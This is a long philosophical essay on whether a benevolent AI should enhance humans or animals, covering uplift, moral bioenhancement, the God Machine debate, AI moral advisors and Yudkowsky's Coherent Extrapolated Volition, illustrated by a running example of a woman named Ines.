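One answer is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it accounts for 60% of metabolism. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have been fatal. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, so a moderate increase in brain growth before birth might have become worthwhile. Bostrom and Ord gave another good answer, that what spreads genes need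 not be what people want. An engineer who could never design a car might still turn one into a usable rain barrel. The third answer is that people have tools and materials that evolution lacked.

Some proposed enhancements are hard to judge. Stimulants such as modafinil let people sleep less, but they may cause hidden harm because sleep has functions that scientists understand poorly. If sleep only saved energy, cutting it would be harmless for anyone with enough to eat. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe suggest that people who feel it is hubris to improve on nature may be vaguely recognizing how often such interventions backfire.

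The test is useful but incomplete in Ines's case. Perhaps people evolved to remember injuries because a reputation for holding grudges deterred cheats in small bands without courts. Courts now deter some cheating, which would count as a change in circumstances. But the same memory for what others have done keeps her loyal to a friend in prison, and friends still need that loyalty. The test can help an AI predict what she would lose, but not judge how much her loyalty is worth.

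### People with nothing left to do

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* is about what could still go wrong if an AI avoided every such mistake and looked after people superbly. His example is the Culture, the civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens are healthy, rich and beautiful, and live for around four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the major ships and cities and can do anything that matters better than a human can. The humans play elaborate games, but they don't get smarter as they age. Yudkowsky compares the Minds with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four children are "just along for the ride".

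He would put no cap on intelligence and would let existing people grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life, before anyone creates new superintelligent beings alongside them. Partly for that reason, he thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, be a powerful system without consciousness, so that it does not take over the central role.

This is a problem for anyone who would simply preserve people, because an AI that left everyone's capacities alone and did everything important itself could keep human nature intact while making human effort pointless. Enhancement could avoid this, but only if people do some of the growing themselves. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that among six billion people, somebody's ideal pace of growth would be "really really fast". That person would soon overshadow everyone else just as the Minds do, and it would be strange to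 hold her back because others were not ready. Another reader thought people needed something like the Minds to protect them from tyrants. Neither objection shows that the Culture's citizens already have enough to do, but the first suggests that abolishing the Minds would not solve that problem for long.

### Uplifting animals

Uplift means raising the capacities of a being that, unlike the people discussed so far, cannot understand or ask for the change. Most of the debate has been about apes, dolphins and elephants. The bioethicist Sarah Chan argued in *Should We Enhance Animals?* (2009) that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, enhancing animals can be one too.

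Dvorsky (2021), in *All Together Now*, bases a longer case on the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it, including their class, talents and intelligence. He thought they would choose cautiously and make the worst position as good as possible. Dvorsky adds species to the list of things they don't know. He argues that anyone who might turn out to be a chimpanzee in a world run by humans would want the chimpanzee to have access to uplift. He treats the technology as what Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want, and concludes that withholding it from animals would be unjust.

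Dvorsky uses the same device to address consent. No one can explain uplift to an ape, so someone must decide for it. He argues that a rational chooser who did not know her species would agree to uplift, so humanity can assume the animals' consent. He also suggests "uplift sampling", in which scientists would uplift a few animals and ask them whether the change was desirable. He concedes that such an animal would in effect be a new person, but says that if it kept its memories, it might look back on its old life as an adult looks back on childhood.

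The argument's weak point is its imaginary chooser. She reasons, plans and cares about political participation, so she already has what uplift would provide and would hate to lose it, whereas a chimpanzee has never had it. If the worst thing about being a chimpanzee is living at the mercy of humans, the chooser could ask for forests and legal protection rather than uplift. Sampling could show, for example, whether uplifted apes were lonely or in pain, but their approval would come from minds that the change had created.

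Dvorsky's historical examples also count against presuming consent. He describes the European colonization of the Americas as a case of "memetic uplift", or uplift through culture, and acknowledges that it was traumatic and sometimes forced. His happier example differs in that the people involved asked to join the other society. They were a group of nearly 80 Nukak, a nomadic people in Colombia, who left the jungle in 2006. One young mother said that walking in the jungle hurt her feet.

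Other supporters of uplift want to end animals' dependence on people. In Vice's *If We Can Make Animals Smarter, Should We?*, James Hughes asks whether humans have obligations to help neighboring species reach "sufficient cognition" and leave humanity's custody, though he would not start with dolphins yet. Many stories about uplift end in disaster, but in Gizmodo's *Should We Upgrade the Intelligence of Animals?*, the novelist David Brin says nearly all of them assume people will do it stupidly, because that makes for an easy plot.

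Some opponents object to the motive. In First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution* (2012), a critic suspects that transhumanists want uplift at least partly to destroy the idea that humans are exceptional. That motive would not show that uplift was bad for a chimpanzee. *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* makes a better objection: people who still deny full standing to other humans because of race, class or gender would hardly grant it to apes. An uplifted ape would live as a curiosity, "a bug in a glass jar", able to understand its position. Dvorsky shares some of this fear and wants legal personhood for uplifted animals. An AI could enforce their rights, but it could not make people welcome the animals without changing the people too.

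### Whether a chimpanzee could be wronged

A change can wrong a being that doesn't understand it. A speaker whose slides the National Academies published starts from the principle that sentient animals have a welfare of their own, and that only very compelling reasons can justify harming them on purpose. An adult chimpanzee has companions, a rank and places it knows. If uplift cut it off from these, it would suffer, even though it could never have understood the plan. Changing an embryo avoids this harm because an embryo has no established life to disrupt, but the resulting animal could still grow up with no one like it.

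It is harder to say whether a chimpanzee is wronged when people leave it as it is. It can't complain, but neither can a baby whose doctors withhold a treatment that would prevent brain damage, and the baby is certainly wronged. One difference is that the baby is missing something normal for a human, while the chimpanzee is missing nothing normal for a chimpanzee. Supporters of the beneficence argument can't easily appeal to this difference, because they have already said that only the quality of a life matters morally, not whether it is normal. They must either accept Chan's conclusion or show that intelligence would not make a chimpanzee's life better.

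Bostrom considers an objection to human enhancement that might count against uplift. A clover would gain nothing by growing into a rhododendron, because a clover can thrive just as much as a rhododendron can. He replies in part that the clover would presumably cease to exist, whereas a person could survive becoming posthuman. A chimpanzee that acquired language, long-term plans and a sense of justice would be closer to the clover's case than Ines would be with a better memory. Its present good might then require safety, health and company, but not uplift.

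Enhancing an animal could also create a new person, which leaving it alone would not. According to *Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, making monkeys' brains more human raises no special problem of moral status unless the monkeys develop the self-consciousness that makes someone a person. If they do, they have a person's claims, including claims against whoever changed them. This gives an AI some reason to be cautious about enhancing animals, but not to leave them hungry or sick.

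### An AI's view of us

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom compares humans with chimpanzees, which cannot understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendships. Humans may be just as unable to understand posthuman ones. If a benevolent AI is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, perhaps it may uplift humans by presuming their consent, as humans might when uplifting chimpanzees.

The comparison is only partly right, as apes themselves show. Dvorsky describes eight bonobos in a research house in Iowa who could watch the front door on a camera and decide who came in. They communicated through touchscreens with more than 250 symbols, and one could answer questions at about the level of a three-year-old. A bonobo could refuse a visitor, and it could also pull away from a needle. But the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubts that bonobos can think about the past or future. If he is right, a bonobo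 could object to the injection but not to becoming a different kind of mind.

Ines can object to both. She can ask whether she would still visit her friend in prison, and a truthful AI could tell her. Dvorsky relied on presumed consent only because no one could ask the animals. Ines can be asked about changes of that size, so the case for presuming consent doesn't apply to her, and supporters of enhancement would still need her permission even if they would uplift apes without it.

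The comparison between Ines and the bonobo holds better for much larger changes. Bostrom likens the difficulty of grasping a posthuman life to that of visualizing a 200-dimensional shape, which a person can define but not picture. Ines could understand a description of such a life and still not know what she was refusing, much as the bonobo can shut the door without knowing what it is refusing. This is a problem for people who rely on humanity's refusal as the reason to preserve it, because a refusal carries less weight the less the person understands. They can still insist that an AI may not override the refusal, but they would then have trouble defending uplift for an ape that struggles.

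People can also understand a small first step, take it, and then be better able to judge the next, whereas a chimpanzee cannot knowingly take even the first. Bostrom's condition that a person freely choose each step uses this ability, although someone who agreed to every step might still reach an outcome she would have refused at the start.

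## Making people morally better

Unlike better health, memory or mood, moral enhancement mainly benefits people other than the one who receives it, so its supporters have an extra argument against leaving people alone. Ines's sister, for example, gains nothing if Ines becomes cleverer, but she could benefit if Ines becomes more forgiving.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Julian Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from their book of the same name, reason roughly as follows:

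1. For most of history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150 and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Their moral feelings suit those conditions. They care most about people close to them and about the near future, and they feel little responsibility for harm they cause jointly with many others.
2. Technology now lets people do harm across the world and far into the future. It has increased their power to harm more than their power to benefit.
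3. Moral motivation has hardly changed in the meantime. As a result, people are failing to deal with climate change, and they possess weapons that could end worthwhile life on Earth.
4. Moral education has had only modest success over the last two thousand years. Democracy is unlikely to do better, because voters share the biases in step 1.
5. Moral motivation partly depends on biology, so drugs, genetic changes or devices that act on the brain could in principle strengthen it.
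6. People should therefore urgently look for such methods and, if they turn out to be safe and effective, use them alongside moral education.

John Harris, who defends a duty to enhance people in other ways, attacked the second step. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes in 2007, and that hardly anyone gets the chance to save 32 lives so fast. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) called this absurd, citing a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a plane carrying 290 people, and vaccination programs that have saved millions. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu replied that most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, whereas the passenger could save 290 people only because somebody else had put them in danger. Their reply seems right about what a single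 person can do, but it does not show that motives are the best thing to fix.

Harris would rather make people cleverer. He argues that better science could produce vaccines and deflect asteroids, and that more intelligent people might cause fewer disasters through incompetence, which moral enhancement would do little to prevent. Persson and Savulescu see no need to choose between making people cleverer and making them morally better. They add that intelligence does not cure weakness of will, since many people know they ought to help the global poor and don't. Robert Sparrow objects that they blame human nature for problems that arise mostly from economic and political inequality. He observes in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that some societies have avoided or managed many of these threats for long periods without altering anyone's biology. He expects removing the rewards for selfish and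 short-sighted behavior to achieve more than any drug.

Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, also argues against the whole proposal by raising a bootstrapping problem. If people's motives are too poor for them to handle nuclear weapons, they are presumably too poor for a technology that alters motives. Savulescu and Persson accept that this is a serious risk. Sparrow adds that authoritarian governments would find it easier to make people docile than to make them good.

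A benevolent AI would ease the bootstrapping problem because it would not share human biases, but it would also make moral improvement less urgent. A system that could trace a homemade virus to its source, or design a vaccine within days, could prevent many catastrophes without changing anyone's motives. The argument from catastrophe is therefore strongest in a world with dangerous technology and no benevolent AI.

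### Weakening bad emotions

In *Moral Enhancement*, Thomas Douglas (2008) argues only that biomedical enhancement is sometimes permissible, and his case does not rely on an emergency. By his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that makes it reasonable to expect that her future motives, taken in sum, will be better than they would otherwise have been.

People disagree about which motives are good, with some admiring sympathy and others correct reasoning. Douglas avoids this disagreement by looking for "counter-moral emotions", which are bad motives on any plausible view or interfere with all the good ones. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Someone with that racial aversion might feel less sympathy for members of those groups and misjudge their claims when trying to be fair. Douglas admits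 that aggression is sometimes the right response, such as when a stranger is being attacked in the street.

He then imagines a man called Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens certain emotions. The pill has no side effects, and Smith freely chooses whether to take it. If he does, it is for the best possible reasons. Douglas finds no convincing objection to his taking it. Sandel's advice to accept what is given seems misplaced when what is given is a bad motive. The pill might alter something central to Smith's character, but that is a reason to refuse it only if the trait has some value.

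Harris doubts that real pills would be so precise. He thinks racial prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. He also argues, following the philosopher Peter Strawson, that strong aversions are part of caring about people. In his view, someone who felt no aversion toward a man who had tortured her friend would lack something necessary for morality. Persson and Savulescu reply that anger should be proportionate and directed at people who deserve it, and that a stronger sense of justice would keep it that way.

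Ines's grudge looks like a counter-moral emotion, but it comes from the same temperament as her loyalty. Damping it would count as moral enhancement under Douglas's definition only if her remaining motives were better overall. His argument is about a man who chooses his own pill, so it doesn't show that an AI may choose one for her.

Douglas also considers how better motives in one person can bring out worse behavior in another. Two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree on a quota to let fish stocks recover. Jim is selfish and knows Jack's motives. If he knows Jack will overfish, he gets a payoff of 5 by respecting the quota and 1 by overfishing, so he respects it. If he knows Jack will respect the quota, he gets 10 by doing the same and 11 by overfishing, so he overfishes. With slightly different payoffs, Jack's honesty would have the opposite effect on Jim, and Douglas doubts that moral enhancement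 would increase cheating overall. But an AI that enhanced only some people would need to predict how the others would treat them.

### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson went further in a 2012 thought experiment, the God Machine, which is the closest the literature comes to a benevolent AI that edits people. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only to prevent gravely immoral acts such as murder, torture and rape. When a man is about to decide to kill someone, or has just decided to, the machine changes his mind or makes him forget the idea. It would let him shoplift or cheat on his taxes, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only to prevent something worse.

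Persson and Savulescu use the machine to test whether the horror most people feel at the idea has a rational basis, and they don't expect anyone to build it. They deny that it is moral enhancement, because it removes the ability to do wrong without improving people's motives. They compare it to the law, which already restricts freedom to protect victims, although a person can still break a law.

Harris asked how anyone could regulate or review such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. But there would be permanent lists of prohibited acts, such as killing and torturing innocent people, and of permitted acts. If the assembly's members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise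 to power in 1933.

This gives the machine far more power than preventing murders requires. Whoever wrote the permanent lists would bind every later assembly, and the members might never notice that the machine had stopped them. If the lists contained a mistake, nobody could correct it.

The machine would also affect people who never planned a crime. According to *Objections to the God machine thought experiment*, people would seem unable to give themselves or others deserved praise for refraining from atrocities. A man who once wanted to kill his business partner and then changed his mind could not tell whether the machine had caused the change.

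### The freedom to fall

Harris's main objection takes its name from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks human freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. If people could not do wrong, doing right would no longer be a choice, and he sees no virtue in doing what one must. He says he would not want to give up that freedom even for survival.

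Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma about free will. If people can be free even though prior causes fully determine what they do, then a drug that made them more often do what they think is good would leave them as free as naturally kind people are now. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no drug could fully determine them either. Douglas makes a related point in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. If Milton's line means people are already good enough, it is clearly false. If it means they have the capacity to be good, helping them use that capacity does not conflict with the line.

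These replies work well for a drug that strengthens sympathy, since a person with more sympathy can still decide not to act on it. But they don't justify the God Machine, which overrides decisions. To defend it, Persson and Savulescu borrow an idea from Harry Frankfurt. They imagine a device in someone's brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. If she decides rightly by herself, the device never operates, and she seems to deserve as much credit as anyone else. In the same way, they argue, someone who is happy to stay in a room stays there freely even if, unknown to him, the door is locked.

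Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* with the case of a woman whose government has secretly cancelled her passport. She never tries to travel and never finds out, but she has still lost a freedom she valued. His grimmer example is seriously ill people who hoard painkillers so that they can choose when to die. If the machine replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, those patients would lose something even if they never tried to take the pills.

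Both sides may be right, because one is discussing credit and the other freedom. Whether a woman deserves credit for an act depends on how she came to do it, and a device that never intervened played no part in that. Her freedom also depends on what else she could have done.

The machine's defenders can accept that it reduces freedom and still think the loss is worth it. Persson and Savulescu cite Ivan Karamazov, the character in Dostoevsky's novel who asks why a child should suffer so that people can know good and evil. The freedom to torture her is worth very little compared with the harm to her. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reports that the philosopher David DeGrazia also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, since moral behavior matters regardless of how free it is. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) thinks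 Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to fall is worth more than people acting morally.

Sparrow's objection is harder to answer because it concerns power. He uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The God Machine has the same kind of power over everyone, including people who never think of committing a crime, since whatever it uses to stop a murder could also control any other choice. The comparison with law is only a partial reply, because citizens can argue against a law and repeal it, while the machine would prevent any change to its permanent lists. Sparrow's objection applies to any AI that can rewrite minds at will, even one that leaves Ines as she is.

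### Voluntary, compulsory or secret

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains why. The people most likely to bring about "ultimate harm", meaning humanity destroying itself, are the least likely to volunteer for treatment, so a voluntary program would mostly improve people who were already fairly decent.

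Persson and Savulescu have since moved away from compulsion, and Harris argues that this undermines their case. He reasons that if one malicious person can destroy the world, improving people's motives on the whole is not enough, and only something like the God Machine could guarantee safety. Persson and Savulescu had already partly answered this in 2011, when they wrote that moral enhancement is necessary but not sufficient to remove the danger. Fewer dangerous people would still mean less risk. But reducing the risk is a weaker reason to force treatment on billions of people who threaten nobody than guaranteeing safety would be.

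The philosopher Vojin Rakić has defended a voluntary program. He argues that compulsion would take away a freedom central to being human, and that its supporters are biased toward survival above all else. He proposes that governments encourage people to enroll with benefits such as tax relief. This respects people's choices, but it does not solve the problem of fanatics who refuse to enroll.

Parker Crutchfield goes in the opposite direction in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019). He argues that if compulsory moral enhancement is justified, it is a public health measure, and that by public health standards a secret program would be better than an open one. An open program would have to threaten or punish people who refused, while a secret one could treat everybody equally and let them get on with their plans. But people who don't know about a program can't object to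 it, vote against it or report what has gone wrong. If the treatment slowly dulled people's loyalty to their friends, nobody outside the program would know where to look for the cause.

A third possibility is to force moral enhancement only on those who pose the greatest danger. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* notes that some writers would force treatment on psychopaths, and that coercing them can look more acceptable because society already punishes them. A very capable AI would make this option more tempting because it might be able to identify dangerous people in advance, which would also weaken the case for treating everyone else. But an AI that could identify a would-be bomber could also alert the police or disable the bomb, so it would need a further reason to alter his mind.

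### What drugs have achieved so far

Most of the evidence for moral enhancement comes from short laboratory games. Savulescu and Persson review it in their God Machine paper, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. The most famous experiment, by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues in 2005, tested oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding. Participants inhaled either oxytocin or a placebo. Then an "investor" decided how much money to send to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to send back. Investors who had taken oxytocin sent more, and 13 of the 29 sent everything they had, compared with 6 of the 29 who took the placebo.

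That result has not held up well. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including a member of Kosfeld's team, repeated the experiment with several hundred people. They found no effect on trust in the condition designed to match the original.

Even where oxytocin seemed to work, it did not clearly make people better. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues gave people dilemmas in which one person had to die to save several others. Those who took oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference in the placebo group. In a money game, oxytocin increased cooperation within a group but reduced cooperation with outsiders when this helped the group. Savulescu and Persson want to correct this kind of narrow sympathy, and they concede that oxytocin alone would not cure it.

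The results for serotonin, a brain chemical that affects mood, are also ambiguous. Wai Tse and Alyson Bond found that people who took citalopram, an antidepressant that leaves more serotonin available in the brain, divided money more fairly with a stranger. In another study, lowering serotonin made people less cooperative, but only if they were treated in the first session. Molly Crockett and colleagues found that people with lowered serotonin rejected unfair offers more often in a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. So a drug that raises serotonin might make people easier to exploit. The rejections could reflect either a stronger sense of justice or less reluctance to hurt the other player.

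Savulescu and Persson also report their own research on propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure. The drug reduced unconscious racial bias but also made people less inclined to make utilitarian judgments, which favor whatever does the most good overall. A utilitarian would count the second effect as a moral decline.

Other methods have produced similarly limited changes. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, stimulation is more likely to change some kinds of moral decision than to make people morally better in general. Some researchers now see psychedelic drugs as candidates, but *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (2025) is a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments and reports no trial. None of these experiments shows that a drug can give someone a lastingly better character. An AI that understood the brain much better might find such a drug, but for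 now the fifth step of Savulescu and Persson's argument is unproven.

### Advisers and questioners

An AI could also try to improve people by talking to them. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", which would gather the relevant facts and tell a person which option best fit the values and principles she had given it. It would not get tired, overlook information or make an exception in its own favor. If Ines told it that she valued fairness above pride, it might point out that her sister had spent the money on their mother's debts and advise Ines to call her.

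Ines keeps her values and makes the final decision, but the adviser does the reasoning in between. She might follow good advice for years without getting better at judging such matters herself. If her values were cruel, the advice could be cruel too, unless the designers had added limits.

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI modeled on Socrates. It would supply facts and test a person's reasoning without telling her what to do. It might ask Ines what she means by betrayal, or why she forgave a friend who went to prison but not a sister who sold a house. She would have to work out the answers herself, and could decide that the two cases are different. Lara defends the idea further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could Have a Socrates?* He objects to drugs that act on moral emotions, even if the person taking them consents, because they bypass her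 reasoning and make her a "passive recipient" of the change.

The Socratic AI leaves the most work to the user, so it depends on her willingness to do it. It offers little help to someone who knows what is right but lacks the will to act. This problem led Persson and Savulescu to turn to biology. The Socratic AI is also not fully neutral, because whoever chooses the questions influences the answers, and chatbots can already shift people's moral judgments.

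### Who decides what "better" means

Sparrow points out that the term "moral enhancement" already takes sides in moral philosophy. Someone who judges acts by their results may count any drug that makes people behave better as moral enhancement. Kantians, and people who think morality is mainly about character, want people to act for the right reasons, so a drug that filled everyone with indiscriminate love would not qualify. Douglas adds that the best motives vary with a person's role. A judge may do best to rely on careful legal reasoning, and a parent on love. More sympathy would improve a cold man, but probably not someone already overwhelmed by it.

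Persson and Savulescu name altruism and a sense of justice as the central moral dispositions. They accept that strengthening these would weaken family ties insofar as those ties lead to nepotism, and they don't regard this as a loss. An AI that adopted their view might be troubled by Ines's loyalty as well as her grudge. She visited one prisoner every month because he was her friend, while other prisoners had no visitors. By an impartial standard, her time might have done more good elsewhere. But someone who thinks friendship is part of a good life may consider the visits the best thing she has ever done.

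Ines would be treated differently under the other proposals. The God Machine would do nothing, because refusing to speak to a sister is not a grave crime. The argument from catastrophe gives no reason to alter her, since her grudge endangers nobody outside the family. Harris would tell her about the debts and let her think. Douglas would allow her to take a pill if she freely chose it and it was likely to improve her motives overall, but judging that requires weighing her forgiveness against her loyalty. The AI could weigh them by her own ideals, which would avoid imposing somebody else's moral theory. But she formed those ideals with the temperament the pill would change, and she might rank loyalty above forgiveness partly because she finds forgiving so hard.

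## Doing what people's idealized selves would want

Ines's ideals may depend too much on her temperament for her to judge it fairly, but an AI could work out what she would want if she knew more and were closer to the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an extremely capable AI do this for everyone alive and act where their idealized wishes agreed, rather than decide for itself whether people should stay as they are.

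Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's "volition", which is for box B, because Fred asked for A only to get the diamond. An AI that gave him box A would follow his instructions without helping him.

The diamond illustrates the first clause of Yudkowsky's definition, which asks what people would want if they "knew more". For Ines, that could mean knowing how her sister spent the money from the house. The second clause, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought prefer a much simpler method.

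### Fred, Steve and the wish to be better

The third clause concerns what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were", and it bears most directly on human nature. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says someone has to stop Steve from hurting people, but an AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he stopped believing in celestial beings. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

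Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", what people are, from the "humane", what they wish they were, and thinks CEV should serve both. CEV therefore wouldn't protect hatred merely because it is an old part of human nature, whereas Cohen's conservatism might. But the standard for improving people has to come from their own wishes.

The clause does not by itself require the AI to remove Fred's hatred. The AI imagines a less hateful Fred to find out what he would want, and it can refuse to help with the murder while leaving his brain alone. Whether to change him is a separate question that depends on his volition. Similarly, a more forgiving Ines might want to phone her sister but keep the temperament that led her to go to the prison every month.

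The fourth clause, "had grown up farther together", is there because people don't develop alone. An AI that imagined each person reasoning in isolation would miss what people learn from one another, including how to be kinder. The final clauses let people's wishes govern the procedure itself. For example, Fred could want his hatred left out of the calculation, or humanity could want a different procedure altogether.

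### Where people agree

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes "cohere", and leave options open where it could not predict what humanity would decide. Coherence depends on how many people share a wish and on how strong and settled it is. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

One reason Yudkowsky gives to expect agreement is that many disputes rest on factual mistakes, or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that hatreds cancel out, like those between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while goodwill adds up. Gandhi loved everyone, so his wishes reinforced those of people like him. This makes it plausible that people would agree to prevent wars. It is a weaker reason to expect agreement about human nature, because two people who love everyone can still disagree about whether a world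 without grief would be better.

Several recent works doubt that such agreement exists. Laukkonen and colleagues see CEV as a precursor of their own approach, but they do not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that people can't settle conflicts between their values by appealing to preferences about how to settle them, because those preferences are values too and people will disagree about them as well.

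CEV's defenders can accept much of this. Yudkowsky allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent, and said the AI must not force an answer. Arbital adds that an AI can protect people from another AI bent on turning everything into paperclips, even if those people will never agree on pizza toppings. But if people's idealized selves also disagree about whether to keep grudges or grief, an AI following CEV would preserve those traits simply because of that disagreement.

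*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises another problem, which is that the target can change over time. This is especially serious for an AI that can alter people. If it acted on today's volitions and made everyone more forgiving, the next extrapolation would start from more forgiving people, and the AI would have partly caused their agreement.

### How far to extrapolate

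Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation of what a person would want. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when there is a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much her wishes contradict each other, as when she would reject a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. She would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need long education and argument before one at a medium distance became obvious, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

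Fred's wish not to kill Steve is at a medium distance. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should normally stop at a short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too eager to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should leave the decision to him. Yudkowsky lets the AI go further because he does not think a powerful system helps Fred by explaining why his wish will kill him and then granting it.

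The AI still needs a way to handle advice that nobody can understand. In the 2004 essay, distance, spread and muddle weaken advice to do something much faster than they weaken advice to stop. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake. That may not be a good reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Steering toward one narrow outcome rules out far more possible futures than avoiding one does.

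Suppose an AI could remove everyone's capacity to hold grudges. It should not do so if only people's distant selves would favor the change, for reasons nobody alive could follow. It should probably also refuse if those distant selves would be horrified by the loss, even if most people now wanted the change. It could go ahead only if less distant selves, whose reasons people today could come to understand, would strongly agree and few would strongly object.

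This favors keeping existing traits when the case for losing them is obscure, but a "stop" can also apply to something people already do. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look for practices that later generations would see the way people now see slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

But within two days of writing the essay, he withdrew this asymmetry as a fixed part of the procedure. He had mixed up a way of choosing a future with a description of a good one. If the first procedure always required compromise, people might be unable to agree to drop that requirement, and they would be stuck with the programmers' mistakes. He still suggested the rule for a good world, and perhaps for the first procedure if it did not make better rules too hard to adopt. So people who like CEV for its caution about changing human nature can't take that caution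 for granted.

### A way to choose, and who gets a say

After this correction, CEV is what Yudkowsky calls an "initial dynamic", the process an AI starts with to find out what people want next. They might choose a constitution, another kind of AI, or no AI at all. If they would not want anyone to act on their extrapolated volitions, the AI should replace itself or shut down.

He also thought CEV could make a "Nice Place to Live" if it set a few background rules that people could learn and otherwise left their lives alone. Under the present background rules, for example, people grow old, lose neurons and die, which he called the opposite of what he would prefer. He hoped people would eventually become wise enough for their direct votes to take over, and he advised them to take it slowly.

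Yudkowsky argues against having the AI simply give each person what her own extrapolated self would want. He reasons that a collective procedure can later decide to let everyone go their own way, whereas separate individual procedures could never revise the rules that connect them. His hardest case is infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, and nothing in its mind points that way, so extrapolating it alone might produce an immensely capable infant. He suspects that most people's volitions would instead require infants to grow up, perhaps to about eighteen, before choosing what to become.

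An infant cannot be preserved by keeping its mind as it is, because human nature includes growing up. Parents already raise infants into adults, so most people would see stopping them from growing up as the interference. Yudkowsky admitted that a later civilization might disagree and did not want to settle the question in advance.

Arbital's version of CEV includes all living humans but excludes other mammals, partly because an extrapolated animal might want something terrible, such as to be uplifted and rule over other animals that suffer. If animals deserve protection, people's extrapolated volitions can protect them, and a small minority that cares strongly might be enough. CEV would thus let idealized humans decide whether to uplift chimpanzees.

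### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could refuse to run the system but could not edit the result until it suited them.

Yudkowsky expects even a good future to cause discomfort, which makes such a future hard to judge. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have asked whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led there. A judge who vetoed everything shocking would protect the prejudices of his own era, but without a judge, a malfunction could go unnoticed. And a judge who saw a future in which nobody held grudges or grieved for long might not be able to tell whether people had grown wiser or the AI had damaged them. Yudkowsky left open whether the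 system would need a judge.

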